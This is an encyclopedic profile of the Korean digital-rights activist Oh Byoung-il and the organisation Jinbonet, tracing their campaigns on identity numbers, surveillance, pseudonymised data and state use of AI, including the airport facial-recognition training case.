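# Oh Byoung-il: Korean digital-rights activist and head of Jinbonet

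## Who Oh Byoung-il is and what Jinbonet does

Oh Byoung-il (오병일) is a South Korean digital-rights activist who heads the Digital Justice Network, a non-governmental organisation. For most of its history, the organisation was called Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, or Jinbonet for short (*jinbo* is Korean for "progressive"). It runs web hosting, email and mailing lists for trade unions and civic groups, and it campaigns on free speech, privacy and surveillance. More recently, it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence in public services and on the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law.

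According to *Byoung-il Oh*, a profile by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Oh is a founding member of Jinbonet, has worked there full time since it opened in 1998 and has been its president since 2019. English texts also translate his Korean title, *daepyo* (대표), as director or representative. Before 2019, he spent about twenty years on the staff of the small group, and much of what it published carries its name rather than his. Oh described the founding in a 2008 interview. Two colleagues, Chang Yeo-kyung and Kim Jeong-woo, have also described it, with different emphases.

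Jinbonet is the Korean member of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that use the internet for social causes. APC's member page now lists it as the Digital Justice Network, "formerly" Jinbonet, but gives no date or reason for the change. The new name came after February 2019, when APC still used the old one in marking the organisation's twentieth anniversary. The work listed under the new name is still hosting and advocacy, so the renaming probably did not reflect a change in what the organisation does.

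### The 1990 files and the 1998 ruling

In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2026 interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang, who worked at Jinbonet from its first year, traces the Korean digital-rights movement to a disclosure in 1990. Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the Defense Security Command, revealed that the Korean military was spying on civilians and proved it with files on floppy disks. Korea had begun to democratise only three years earlier, and the public now learned that the state was still watching people and had already begun using computers to do it.

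Chang describes the lawsuit that followed as the first in Korea to assert a right over personal information. The claimants sought damages from the state. They could not show a break-in or a bodily injury, so they argued that the state wrongs a person simply by using data about them for surveillance. In 1998 the Supreme Court formally recognised that citizens have rights over their personal information.

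The broader legal idea is informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others disclose and use data about them. The Korean constitution does not mention it. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, the Constitutional Court derives the right from general personality rights and the right to privacy. This court, which is separate from the Supreme Court, reviews whether laws and official acts are constitutional. Individuals can complain to it directly, which is why so much Korean privacy activism takes the form of constitutional complaints. In January 2022, for example, a group of phone customers discovered that the authorities had obtained their communications data, and they filed a complaint based on this right. The Constitutional Court of Korea (2022) considered it together with other complaints.

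Much of the data in dispute is linked to the resident registration number, a unique number that the Korean state issues to every citizen and that companies also long used. Anyone who holds the number can match records about the same person across many databases, so it became a natural target for Jinbonet's privacy campaigns.

Chang presents the founding of Jinbonet as a response to this history, which is believable as a motive. But the ruling itself can't have prompted the founding, since activists were already planning the network in 1997. Oh and Kim start their accounts of the founding with the labour movement and don't mention the floppy disks.

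### Why activists wanted their own network

Korean activists saw what computer networks could do for them during a general strike in 1997. As Oh told APC for Jinbonet's tenth anniversary, networks proved useful for organising across borders in every part of the movement. The plan for a "Korean Progressive Network Centre" took shape that year at an international conference on labour media in Seoul. Talks with activists from JCA-NET in Japan and from the LaborNet groups in the United States and Britain encouraged the Koreans. They spent a year on groundwork and launched the service in 1998.

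Oh argued that activists needed their own infrastructure. The state and the new media companies had built the existing infrastructure, he said, and social movements had little say in it. He warned that its owners could easily turn it into "a network of censorship and oppression". He also said activists wanted "to be free from the intervention of capitalism".

Kim, who coordinated Jinbonet's technology policy, described the experience behind that statement to APC in 2006. Before the web, Koreans went online through dial-up bulletin boards run by commercial telecommunications companies, such as Hitel, Chollian and Naunuri. Kim said that in many cases the operators deleted material at the government's request. A union that posted strike notices on one of these boards depended on a company that had strong reasons to keep the government happy. Users organised against the deletions.

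Oh's other argument concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lent to Korea in late 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, with far-reaching conditions on national economic policy. In Oh's view, the intervention weakened Koreans' economic position and human rights. It also gave international institutions influence over Korean policy, while the progressive movements lacked the capacity to act internationally. A network would help by connecting the movements with one another, with individuals and with their counterparts abroad.

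Of these two arguments, only the worry about censorship is a reason to own the servers. A Korean union could have written to a union in London from a commercial email account, so the need for international contacts is a reason to get online and stay in touch. The strike also came before the IMF loan, which suggests that the crisis added urgency to a plan that began for other reasons.

Chang gave a more practical explanation when Namita Aavriti interviewed her in 2018. She said the opposition had just won power for the first time, there was a great desire for social reform, and many movement groups needed help with the new technology. Chang, who was not a technician, had campaigned against internet censorship and an electronic identity card before taking charge of policy at Jinbonet.

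### How the hosting bears on the advocacy

By April 2006 Jinbonet was hosting about 600 organisations with a full-time staff of eight and some volunteers. Its clients included farmers' groups, women's organisations and human rights campaigners, and one of the largest was the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions. Jinbonet ran the service on free software and charged for hosting, which gave it income that did not depend on a ministry or a corporate donor. It is unclear how much it earned this way, but the income was evidently limited, since APC wrote two years later that Jinbonet had faced financial difficulties since its inception.

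More importantly for Jinbonet's advocacy, anyone who runs servers has to decide what to record about users, and sooner or later the police ask for those records. Kim told APC that Jinbonet kept no internet addresses or log files and refused official requests to trace users, whereas commercial services usually handed such data over. Keeping no logs protects users more than refusing requests does, because a court can overrule a refusal but cannot obtain records that don't exist.

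Running servers also gave Jinbonet a direct stake in the law, because compulsory data retention could make it illegal for a host to keep a promise of anonymity. In 2007 a parliamentary committee approved a bill to make mobile operators, credit card firms and transit companies store customers' records for up to a year, and Jinbonet fought it. By 2014 the retention period for internet service providers was three months, according to Jinbonet's GISWatch report, *Communications surveillance in South Korea*. Kim's 2006 description may therefore not match Jinbonet's practice today, though the report doesn't specify whether the three-month rule covered small non-profit hosts.

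Jinbonet's clients include unions and protest groups, whose communications the Korean police have wanted to see. According to GISWatch, the police obtained the mobile phone records of union members and their families, including schoolchildren, during a rail strike in December 2013, and Jinbonet joined the workers in a constitutional complaint. After fifteen years of handling unions' email, Jinbonet already has contact with people who have a grievance about surveillance, and they have some reason to trust it.

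The work carried risks, though their size is hard to judge. In its anniversary article, APC wrote that Jinbonet had faced continuous threats from the state, that members had gone to jail and that the network's existence had been in doubt. APC gave no names, charges or dates and was praising its own member, so these claims should carry less weight than the article's account of the bill.

Kim saw that independent servers gave a group somewhere safe to publish but could not bring it readers. Most Koreans navigated the internet through giant portals such as Naver and Daum, where smaller groups and women often went unheard. He also thought that civic groups' own websites tended to be centralised, sometimes isolated, and poor at outreach. Kim told APC that Korea's technology had reached a high level while its policies for the people remained at a very low one. Thirteen years later, Oh made much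 the same complaint to APC, saying that people-centred policy had not kept up with Koreans' digital skills.

### Partners at home and abroad

Jinbonet usually works with other groups, most closely with the Institute for Digital Rights, a research body that activists set up in 2015 with Jinbonet's support. The institute also develops policy and teaches. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that many of the founders felt separate single-issue campaigns could not keep up with a policy field that was growing fast and becoming more specialised. She became the institute's executive director shortly before her 2018 interview with Aavriti, after about twenty years at Jinbonet. Around the same time, a new government appointed her a part-time member of the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's data protection authority, which she called very unusual for an activist. Oh stayed in campaigning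 and became head of Jinbonet the following year.

Jinbonet relies on alliances with lawyers for court cases. An early case concerned Article 53 of a 1995 law, which a state ethics committee used to close websites, including an anti-conscription site in May 2002. The Constitutional Court struck the article down a month later, after criticism from Jinbonet and the group Lawyers for a Democratic Society, according to the country survey *Internet Enemies*. The victory was partial, because Parliament replaced the words "dangerous content" with "illegal content" and the committee kept its powers to monitor and punish. The order of events doesn't establish how much the critics influenced the judges.

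The coalitions can be very large on major issues. In April 2006, about 150 civic groups, internet media outlets and human rights organisations joined a press conference against a law that made websites verify the identity of people who posted comments.

APC is Jinbonet's main channel to the world outside Korea. Jinbonet joined in 2001, the year it hosted an APC workshop on internet rights in Asia, but the two had run joint campaigns on workers' rights before 2000. Kim considered language the first barrier to international solidarity, and much of Jinbonet's work with APC is putting Korean cases into English. For example, Jinbonet's 2014 surveillance report appeared in APC's yearly survey, *Global Information Society Watch*. For Oh, the relationship has also been a form of protection. He told APC in 2019 that when government regulation threatened Korean civil society, APC "was always there,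 supporting us".

Jinbonet and APC also work together at the United Nations. UN committees periodically review whether states comply with the human rights treaties they have joined, and civic groups can submit their own reports alongside the government's. In February 2017 Jinbonet, APC and Open Net Korea, another digital-rights group, sent a report to the committee on economic, social and cultural rights. APC's *South Korea*, a dated list of the joint work, records that the report dealt with copyright as an obstacle to cultural rights online. Jinbonet also addresses international bodies on its own. When ministers of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, met in Seoul in June 2008 with "confidence" among their slogans, Jinbonet (2008) replied that Korean internet policy had been pursuing "control". Both texts are the work of organisations, and Oh's membership alone is not enough to credit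 either to him personally.

The National Human Rights Commission of Korea, established in 2001, has been the state body most receptive to such arguments. It handles complaints about rights violations and discrimination, and can recommend but not impose changes to laws and policies. By November 2009 it had received more than 41,000 complaints, according to the foreword to *결정례집*, a volume of its decisions. A separate volume, *정보인권 결정례집*, collects its decisions on information rights from 2002 to 2020. In 2006 Jinbonet petitioned the Commission against the identity rule for websites. More recently, the Institute for Digital Rights contributed research to the Commission's guidelines on AI, according to Chang in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* (2026).

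Jinbonet has a less comfortable relationship with the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), which both promotes the Korean AI industry and administers the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Chang complained to the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the ministry led the drafting without involving civil society and never consulted the Human Rights Commission, even though the law contains provisions on assessing AI's impact on basic rights.

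## Campaigns on identity numbers, surveillance and personal data

### Resident registration numbers

South Korea issued its first resident registration numbers in 1968 and adopted the current 13-digit format in 1975. The digits reveal the holder's date of birth and sex, so anyone who knows both can work out the first seven. For decades, the digits also revealed a region. Until 2016, Koreans generally could not replace a leaked registration number as they could a leaked password.

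Companies lost millions of these numbers. In 2008 hackers broke into the shopping site Auction. A 2014 government hearing paper puts the number of affected members at 10.81 million, while Oh and Jinbonet put it at 18 million. In January 2014 an employee of a credit-information firm took 85 million customer records from three card companies, again including registration numbers.

After the Auction break-in, Jinbonet's activists asked the Ministry of Public Administration and Security for new identity numbers. The ministry told them this was impossible, according to Jinbonet's June 2008 statement to the OECD meeting in Seoul. But according to government figures, local authorities corrected 192,969 numbers between 2001 and 2013, mostly because entries in the family register had changed. North Korean defectors could also change their numbers once, because the region code exposed them. The state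 could therefore replace numbers, but it had decided that a leak was not a good enough reason to do so.

The right to informational self-determination gave the activists a legal argument, but a difficult one. The Constitutional Court recognised the right in 2005, in a case about the fingerprints the state takes for identity cards, but upheld the fingerprinting. Anyone challenging identity numbers therefore had to show that their use restricted the right excessively.

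In a written statement for a public hearing in 2014, Oh, then Jinbonet's secretary general, identified three faults with the resident registration number. He argued that it discloses personal details and so invites discrimination, that its holder can hardly ever change it, and that every sector uses it to link records, which makes it worth stealing and makes each theft more damaging. Oh considered this last fault the main cause of the leaks. He proposed random digits, a right to a new number when needed, and separate numbers for tax, social security and other fields, with the registration number used only for resident registration. The National Human Rights Commission of Korea had recommended much the same on 8 August that year.

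The hearing was about a government-backed study by Keum Chang-ho of the Korea Research Institute for Local Administration. Keum compared six replacement schemes but left out separate numbers for each field, arguing that they would abolish the single-number system. Oh replied that this excluded the central problem. He was right, because a new random number would become a master key like the old one if every bank and hospital collected it. He was willing to support a random replacement if the law also restricted its use and let people change it.

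The government's better argument was cost. Keum estimated that new identity cards would cost about 160 billion won and changes to public computer systems 310 to 400 billion won. The ministry official who opened the hearing warned of inconvenience and said that any change needed broad social agreement. Oh answered that the existing system also caused harm, through fraud and public anxiety, but he did not quantify it.

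Litigants achieved more than the hearing had when the Constitutional Court ruled on 23 December 2015 that the ban on changing resident registration numbers was unconstitutional. Lee (2015) reported in *Resident registration number change should be allowed* that the court kept the law in force until the end of 2017 to avoid confusion and told the National Assembly to revise it by then. According to the legal study *주민등록법 제7조 헌법불합치결정과 개정 법률에 관한 연구*, the judges accepted that the numbering system had a legitimate purpose but objected to a uniform ban that took no account of the harm a leak could do. On 19 May 2016 the Assembly passed an amendment that lets a committee approve changes.

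The lead case dates from 2013, five years after Jinbonet's request. The activists had identified the right grievance early, but the ruling can't be credited to their request alone.

Oh returned to identity numbers in *A Digital Policy Report Card for South Korea*, his chapter in the Carnegie Endowment volume *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2024). He gave Korea a C for digital identity. People can get a new number only if a leak threatens their life, body or property. Since August 2014 organisations have needed a legal basis to collect the numbers, but most public institutions have one. At the 2014 hearing, Oh had counted more than a thousand laws that still allowed collection.

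The government introduced a substitute for companies to use, called "connecting information", an 88-byte code derived from the registration number by encryption. Each code matches exactly one number, so different companies can use it to recognise the same customer. It doesn't reveal a birth date or sex, which fixes the first of the three faults Oh identified but not the third. Oh calls it effectively a second registration number. Civil society groups filed a constitutional complaint against it in September 2021, arguing that the government had introduced it without any legal basis.

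### The internet real-name rule

Websites held so many registration numbers partly because the state made them check who their users were. From 2004, anyone who posted on an online news site during an election campaign had to use a name that the site could verify against resident registration. In 2007 the government began requiring year-round identity checks on public agencies' sites and large commercial ones.

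Jinbonet fought the rule as an organisation, and Oh's personal share in that work is hard to separate out. After petitioning the Human Rights Commission in 2006, Jinbonet submitted a written statement to the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, *Need for attention on the situation of human rights and ICT*. It argued that people who must identify themselves will hold back criticism. Jinbonet wrote that during a December 2007 dispute over an anti-discrimination law, many members of minorities could not post for fear of exposure.

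The statement also linked the rule to the leaks of registration numbers, which sites had collected because they had to verify users. This was probably the more persuasive point for people who had little sympathy for anonymous commenters, because it presented a rule meant to make the internet safer as a cause of identity theft. Jinbonet had already pointed out in 2008 that Koreans could easily avoid the rule by using Google or YouTube, which did not require them to prove who they were.

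Supporters of the rule expected it to discourage defamation and abuse. The Constitutional Court upheld the election-period version in February 2010, but on 23 August 2012 it struck down the general rule in a case brought by internet users and a media company. The judges found no clear fall in unlawful posts to justify the burden on anonymous speech. The election-period version lasted until January 2021.

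The victory restored only limited anonymity. Korean mobile operators must verify customers' identities before registering SIM cards. In his Carnegie chapter, Oh argued that because of this requirement, registration numbers and connecting information, Koreans still use the internet under their real identities. He sharply criticized a government privacy portal where people can look up every site on which they have verified themselves. The portal helps people close old accounts, but Oh noted that it also means the state can see which services a citizen has joined.

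### Police and intelligence access to communications

According to Jinbonet's 2011 UN statement, police and prosecutors sent online services 143,179 written requests for users' personal information in 2009, and 57,549 requests for records such as internet addresses in 2010. Jinbonet complained that investigators overused these powers, even in cases that did not meet the requirements for an investigation.

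The largest figure concerned base-station searches, in which the police ask an operator for every phone number that a particular mast picked up, then look for suspects among them. An ordinary request covers only a suspect's phone. Jinbonet reported that the police obtained 36.75 million numbers through base-station searches in a single year from the second half of 2009. Korea had about 50 million people at the time, but a phone that passed several searched masts could be counted more than once, so the police did not necessarily have records on three-quarters of the population. The total still shows that the searches collected many bystanders' numbers.

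The government responded at the time by backing a bill to make internet companies install surveillance equipment and retain data. In June 2018 the Constitutional Court found that the legal provisions on base-station searches and on tracking phones' locations did not adequately protect basic rights, and it ordered the legislature to rewrite them. The rail workers' complaint that Jinbonet had joined concerned location tracking, among other practices.

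Intelligence agencies are harder to challenge because their targets rarely learn of the surveillance. In 2015, leaked files from the Italian company Hacking Team showed that Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) had been using the company's RCS program. Such software infects a phone or computer and lets an operator read its contents, so it can get around encryption in transit. The NIS acknowledged buying the program but denied using it against the Korean public.

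In his chapter, Oh used the affair to argue that the NIS should not set cybersecurity policy or run the defence of public networks. The agency is responsible for the cybersecurity of public bodies and has long wanted a firmer legal basis for that work. Oh doesn't object to it gathering intelligence on cyberattacks. He objects to the wider role because the NIS answers to parliament less than other departments do, and because its record of spying on civilians, fabricating espionage cases and interfering in politics gives Koreans good reason to distrust it. He fears the agency could use its role protecting networks to monitor them.

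Public opposition helped defeat two bills that would have given the NIS this authority. The agency then obtained it through what the government presented as a reform. President Moon Jae-in's administration removed the NIS's power to conduct criminal investigations and added cybersecurity to its duties. According to Oh, the government and ruling party did not consider civil society's objections important.

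Oh gave the cybersecurity of government systems an F, the lowest grade in his report card. The grade mostly reflects who is in charge and how little outsiders can check them. He doesn't compare how often Korean agencies and their foreign counterparts are broken into, so the F doesn't measure how secure the systems are. Feigenbaum and Nelson describe Oh as a harsher grader than Nelson, who graded the United States, and warn against using the grades to rank countries.

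### The suit against Google

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. In February 2014 six Korean activists from Jinbonet and three other groups asked Google whether it had passed on their personal information or records of their Gmail use. Google gave a general answer about complying with the law. The activists sued Google and its Korean subsidiary that July.

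The activists relied on a Korean law that entitled users to ask an online service what personal information it had given to third parties. Google responded mainly that its terms of service required disputes to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, and that US law could forbid it to reveal requests from intelligence agencies.

The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) held on 13 April 2023 that consumers can sue in their home country whatever the terms of service say. This applies to Gmail even though it is free, because Google earns money from information about its users. But the protection covers only contracts made for purposes outside work. Two plaintiffs had used Google's services professionally, so they lost their claim against the US company. This is awkward in a surveillance case, because people who use an account for activist work may have the most reason to fear that an agency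 is reading it, yet they have less protection in a Korean court.

For two other plaintiffs, the judges sent the claim against the US company back to the Seoul High Court. They held that a foreign secrecy law alone does not justify refusing to disclose information. A court must ask whether the secrecy duty is compatible with Korean law, whether the need to respect it clearly outweighs the need to protect personal data, and whether the conditions for secrecy have actually been met. Even a company with a valid reason must specify what it is withholding and why. Once an investigation is over and disclosure would no longer harm it, the company must tell the user.

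The activists could not fully enforce this rule. If US law forbids Google even to acknowledge a request, a Korean judge has no practical way to find out whether there was one. Oh accepted this difficulty in an interview with APC. The parties settled while the High Court was rehearing the case, more than a decade after the activists' first request.

Google gave the plaintiffs their personal information, partly through download links and partly by directing them to menus in their own accounts. It also told them that it had received no notice lifting any duty of secrecy. That would be true if the agencies had never asked for the data or if they had asked and the secrecy still applied, so the activists never got an answer to their original question.

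They did get changes for other users. In the settlement, Google agreed to provide a request form in Korean, explain that US law may restrict its answers, respond individually to questions about disclosure to governments, and describe its data processing in more detail. European users already had such a form. Oh said that Jinbonet had confirmed Google's compliance. The Supreme Court's reasoning may matter more in the long run, since other foreign companies can no longer refuse such requests in Korea just by citing a secrecy law in their home country.

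### Pseudonymised data after the 2020 reform

Korea has had a general data-protection law, the Personal Information Protection Act, since 2011. According to Oh, ministries weakened it from the start by refusing to give up the older laws and supervisory powers it should have replaced. The Personal Information Protection Commission could interpret the act, but the interior ministry supervised compliance.

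Successive governments also wanted companies to make more use of personal data. In 2016 President Park Geun-hye's administration issued guidelines that presumed "de-identified" data was no longer personal, so companies could analyse or share it without consent. Companies matched 340 million pieces of consumer data in just over a year. Civic groups filed a complaint against twenty companies and the agencies that had combined the data, and companies stopped relying on the guidelines. The complaint had a sound technical basis, because matching two companies' records on the same customer requires an identifier common to both, and data with such an identifier is hard to call anonymous.

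The Moon government tried negotiation, and at meetings in early 2018 industry, officials and civil society agreed to replace the vague term with "anonymised" and "pseudonymised" data. Anonymised data can no longer be traced to anyone. Pseudonymised data has had names and other details removed or replaced, but someone with additional information can still identify the person. The participants could not agree on what companies should be allowed to do with pseudonymised data without consent. Civil society wanted to allow only academic research and statistics of public value, while industry wanted market research as well.

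The National Assembly passed the reform on 9 January 2020, largely as industry wanted. It allows the use of pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, public-interest archiving and "scientific research", which includes privately funded research. As Oh recounts in his chapter, the groups reasonably objected that the word "scientific" excludes almost nothing, because hardly anyone does research by unscientific methods. A telecommunications company could sell its customers' pseudonymised records to an insurer by describing the purpose as research.

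Yet the same reform gave Korea the independent data regulator that civil society had wanted for years. Oh suspects that the European Union was a major reason for this. The European Commission had found in 2016 that Korea's supervisory body lacked independence, an obstacle to the free transfer of European data to Korea. The regulator became independent in August 2020, and the EU approved Korea's protections in December 2021. Oh gave data protection a B, well above his mark for cybersecurity.

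In October 2020, Jinbonet and three other groups tested the new rules by asking SK Telecom, a large mobile operator, whether it was pseudonymising customers' data and demanding that it stop. Kim's *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit* lists Jinbonet as the Progressive Network Center, another translation of its name. SK Telecom replied that people have only limited rights to see data or halt its use once a company has pseudonymised it. Five subscribers sued in February 2021. Jinbonet's documented role was in the demand that led to the case, and there is no sign that Oh was a plaintiff.

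The subscribers argued that if customers lose their rights once their data is pseudonymised, they have to object beforehand. The act lets people demand that a company stop "processing" their data, and the subscribers said this included pseudonymising it. The Seoul Central District Court agreed on 19 January 2023, describing such a request as the only means of control customers had left. The Seoul High Court upheld the decision on 20 December 2023, as reported in Asia Economy's *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"*.

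The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) overturned it on 18 July 2025. The published judgment masks the company's name, but Lee (2025) identifies it as SK Telecom in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI*. The judges noted that the 2020 reform defined pseudonymisation separately from processing. They reasoned that pseudonymisation lowers the risk of identification, whereas ordinary processing creates risks for the person concerned. They also relied on the legislature's aim of encouraging the use of data in new industries, including AI.

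The point about risk has some merit. If a company is going to keep a customer's records anyway, replacing the name with a code makes them safer. But the subscribers were worried about later uses, because the 2020 reform allows a company to use pseudonymised records for new purposes without asking. The court's reading of the text is also strained. The definition it quotes describes pseudonymisation as *processing* data so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. Open Net (2025) called the decision "simply illogical", pointing out that the law's definition of processing includes editing and value-added processing.

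The Supreme Court returned the case to the Seoul High Court, but its interpretation leaves the subscribers little chance of winning on the same argument. The regulator has since moved in the same direction, issuing revised guidelines on pseudonymised data on 31 March 2026. Min describes the guidelines in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* as a test of how far the boundaries of data protection can stretch while its core principles formally remain in place.

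## From personal data to AI in public services

The SK Telecom subscribers sued in February 2021 over what the company could do with their records. By then, the South Korean government was already letting AI developers train facial recognition on about 170 million immigration records without asking the travellers. When this became public that October, groups that had spent years working on identity numbers and phone records had to challenge how the state builds AI.

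### Travellers' faces as training data

The project began in April 2019 with a memorandum of understanding between the Ministry of Justice, which runs immigration control, and the science ministry. According to The Hankyoreh's *S. Korean government provided 170M facial images obtained in immigration process* (2021), the ministries wanted a system that could identify passengers without a passport scan and detect threatening situations early. Automated airport gates already used one-to-one matching, which checks whether the person at the gate is the person in the passport photograph. The new system would use one-to-many matching, which searches a database to identify a face captured by a camera in the immigration hall. Unlike a one-to-one check, this works on anyone who walks past a camera, without requiring them to stop and cooperate.

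To train the system, the Ministry of Justice gave facial photographs, with each traveller's nationality, gender and age, to the science ministry, which passed them on to private companies. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Oh co-wrote, also lists passport numbers among the shared data. Working in a laboratory that the government had set up, the companies used about 120 million images of foreigners (100 million to train their algorithms and 20 million to test them) and 57.6 million images of Koreans. These figures must be counts of records, not of people.

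Chang Yeo-kyung told a press conference, covered by the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, that the foreigners had crossed the border between August 2010 and October 2021. The Koreans had signed up for the automated gates, handing over a photograph to get through the airport faster. The ministry used their images because the law did not let it collect facial images from other Korean travellers.

The National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which oversaw the project for the science ministry, openly stated its commercial aim. Chang and colleagues quote the agency's estimate that the Ministry of Justice's facial data was worth 500 billion to 1 trillion won. Collecting such images with consent would have cost developers 20,000 to 100,000 won per person, and the agency presented the project as a way to avoid that cost. It expected the technology to spread to banking and shopping. Chang and colleagues count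 12 participating companies, while Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data* gives 24. The companies had no clear service contracts because the government planned to choose the best performers later.

The Ministry of Justice was also filming at Incheon airport, where it installed 88 cameras around immigration in 2020 and planned to draw on about 400 by 2022. It wanted footage of real passengers for software that would recognise "abnormal" behaviour.

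The government had mentioned the project in a June 2019 press release but did not say how it would collect the data or who would use it. These details emerged because Park Joo-min, a Democratic Party lawmaker, asked the ministries for documents, and The Hankyoreh reported the details on 21 October 2021. Justice minister Park Beom-kye told lawmakers that day that he had only just learned of the project. According to The Hankyoreh's *'I first learned of it today'* (2021), he promised to keep the project to a minimum but said he could not cancel it because it rested on an agreement with the science ministry.

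Both ministries said they had acted lawfully. Korean data-protection law allows personal data to be used without consent for purposes reasonably related to the original one. The Ministry of Justice argued that it had collected the photographs to confirm people's identity and was now developing a better way to do so.

Jinbonet and Lawyers for a Democratic Society (Minbyun) announced a class action for victims in Korea and abroad. NextShark's *South Korea sends over 170 million photos of travelers’ faces* lists the Joint Committee with Migrants in Korea among the groups that protested with them, which is unsurprising because two-thirds of the images showed foreigners. At a press conference in November, six groups called it unheard-of for state bodies to give a company biometric data collected for public purposes, according to Vice. Chang often spoke for the coalition that ran the campaign,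 and Oh's own part is hard to separate from Jinbonet's.

Despite what the minister had said, the government gave up the project within about two months, and the Ministry of Justice took down the cameras that were collecting footage.

### Why the victims got no remedy

The Personal Information Protection Commission, the data regulator, investigated the project from December 2021 to April 2022 and found it largely lawful. *Insights from the Incheon Airport Case in South Korea* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) explains the regulator's reasoning. The regulator treated a photograph of a face as ordinary personal information, but the features that software extracts from it as sensitive information. Korean law forbids processing sensitive information unless the person consents or another statute permits it. Nobody had consented, but the Immigration Act lets officials use biometric data for entry and departure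 inspections, and the regulator decided that training an AI system for border control fell within that purpose.

The regulator then classed the companies as the ministry's contractors rather than outside recipients of the data, reasoning that they had no independent interest in it. The only remaining violation was the ministry's failure to disclose the outsourcing properly, for which the regulator fined it 1 million won (about 700 US dollars).

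The finding about the companies is the least convincing part. The promotion agency had described the project as a way to give AI firms data they would otherwise have had to buy. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the firms obtained intellectual property rights from the project and advertised exports to the United States. The exports may have come after the regulator's decision, but the agency's commercial plans came before it.

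The regulator also interpreted the Immigration Act broadly. Chang and colleagues object that the act covers checking travellers against their own records, but not building a system to identify them in a crowd. Lee and colleagues, writing as academics rather than campaigners, also warn that relying on such broad provisions can weaken protection for sensitive data.

About twenty Koreans and foreigners asked the Ministry of Justice whether it had used their data. The ministry replied that it could not identify individuals from facial data alone, even though it sponsored a system for identifying people by their faces. The group applied for mediation, but the ministry destroyed the training data in March 2022 and the mediation committee dismissed the case. In January 2022, Minbyun and other groups had also asked the state audit board to investigate, but the board found insufficient grounds.

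That left the Constitutional Court, where the applicants had filed two complaints between December 2021 and July 2022. On 26 February 2026 the court unanimously dismissed them without deciding whether the use of the data was constitutional. The judges held that the applicants no longer had an interest to protect because the project was over and the data was gone. They also saw no concrete risk that the ministry would do the same again.

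The court attributed the end of the project to media reports and objections from civil society, which supports Chang's view of the case as a campaign success. But stopping the project also helped defeat the legal claim. The companies had already trained their algorithms by the time the ministry destroyed the data, and the destruction removed the evidence the applicants needed.

The ruling did not decide whether a ministry may train AI on data it collected for another purpose, and legislators may settle that question before the courts do. Chang said in the same 2026 interview that the National Assembly had already allowed developers of self-driving vehicles to use personal data without consent. An amendment under discussion would extend this to AI in general, provided the data regulator approved each use.

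### The 2025 study

Private companies had caused similar problems, and civic groups criticised the Korean chatbot Lee Luda for hate speech and privacy violations. Chang and colleagues argue that public-sector AI should be regulated more strictly because people cannot refuse to deal with border control, the police or the benefits office, as they can with a company's chatbot.

Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights published their study in February 2025 with APC's support. Oh wrote it with Chang, an official of a teachers' union, the chair of a cooperative and another Jinbonet activist. The five did not sign individual chapters, so readers cannot tell which findings are Oh's. They worked mainly from laws, official plans, other bodies' research and press reports, and asked ministries about what the documents did not cover. They did not test the systems, so the study is stronger on what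 agencies plan and which rules bind them than on how well the software works.

Their first difficulty was finding out which AI systems were in public use, because the government had no official record of them. The best figures came from the Software Policy & Research Institute, which had searched ten years of government procurement records. It found 3,870 AI contracts up to 2022, and AI in 238 of 420 public institutions. The annual value of the contracts rose from 93.8 billion won in 2016 to 1.08 trillion won in 2022. The institute did not sort the contracts by risk, so its figures count a chatbot the same as software that handles emergency calls.

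The rules had not kept pace with the government's use of AI. The interior ministry drafted a practical guide to adopting AI in April 2021 but still had not made it official at the end of 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol told government departments in January 2023 to make active use of ChatGPT, and the ministry produced an eight-page manual four months later.

Korean law is stricter about fully automated decisions. Since 2021 an agency may automate a decision only if it involves no discretion and a statute allows it to be automated. By late 2024 only a law on imported food did so. But people can't use data-protection law to refuse these decisions or demand an explanation, reportedly because they can already use ordinary administrative appeals. Much of the AI used in public services probably falls outside the 2021 rule, because an official formally makes the decision after the software produces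 its result.

### Police, classrooms and welfare offices

The police plans that Chang and colleagues examined would collect data on many bystanders, as base-station searches do, but on a larger scale. The police and two ministries put 32.5 billion won into a camera system that identifies and tracks people by their faces and behaviour, and finished trials in the city of Anyang in November 2023. Under their plan for 2024 to 2028, the police would extend the system nationwide, rate the risk that individual stalkers and sex offenders pose, and set up a centre to predict crime in real time. By 2024 the police data platform linked 297 types of data, 172 of them from outside the force.

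The law behind these projects authorises research and development, but Chang and colleagues could not establish what would authorise the police to use the results on the street. They point to a February 2023 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected two states' laws on automated police data analysis because they set almost no limits on the data or the reasons for analysing it.

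In Korea, the police assess the human rights impact of their own technology. The paper accepts that some investigative methods need secrecy, and proposes an independent body that could examine data and algorithms from the planning stage. This is workable because an inspector can study a system without publishing how it works. However, much of the paper's evidence on policing consists of plans, and the police may not build everything in them.

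AI textbooks drew much wider opposition. The Ministry of Education planned to introduce them in March 2025, starting with mathematics, English and information technology, and to cover most subjects by 2028. To adapt lessons to each pupil, the software would record when pupils logged in, what they clicked and how they answered, both in class and after school. The ministry's sample dashboard also displayed pupils' moods. In reply to a freedom-of-information request about the AI functions, the ministry said only that each developer designed its own textbook within the guidelines.

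Private publishers would hold the data, and because education law gave them no power to process it, they needed consent from pupils or parents. Korean law requires such consent to be freely given, but a pupil can hardly decline the class textbook. Legislation could have solved this problem, though lawmakers would then have had to debate the data collection openly.

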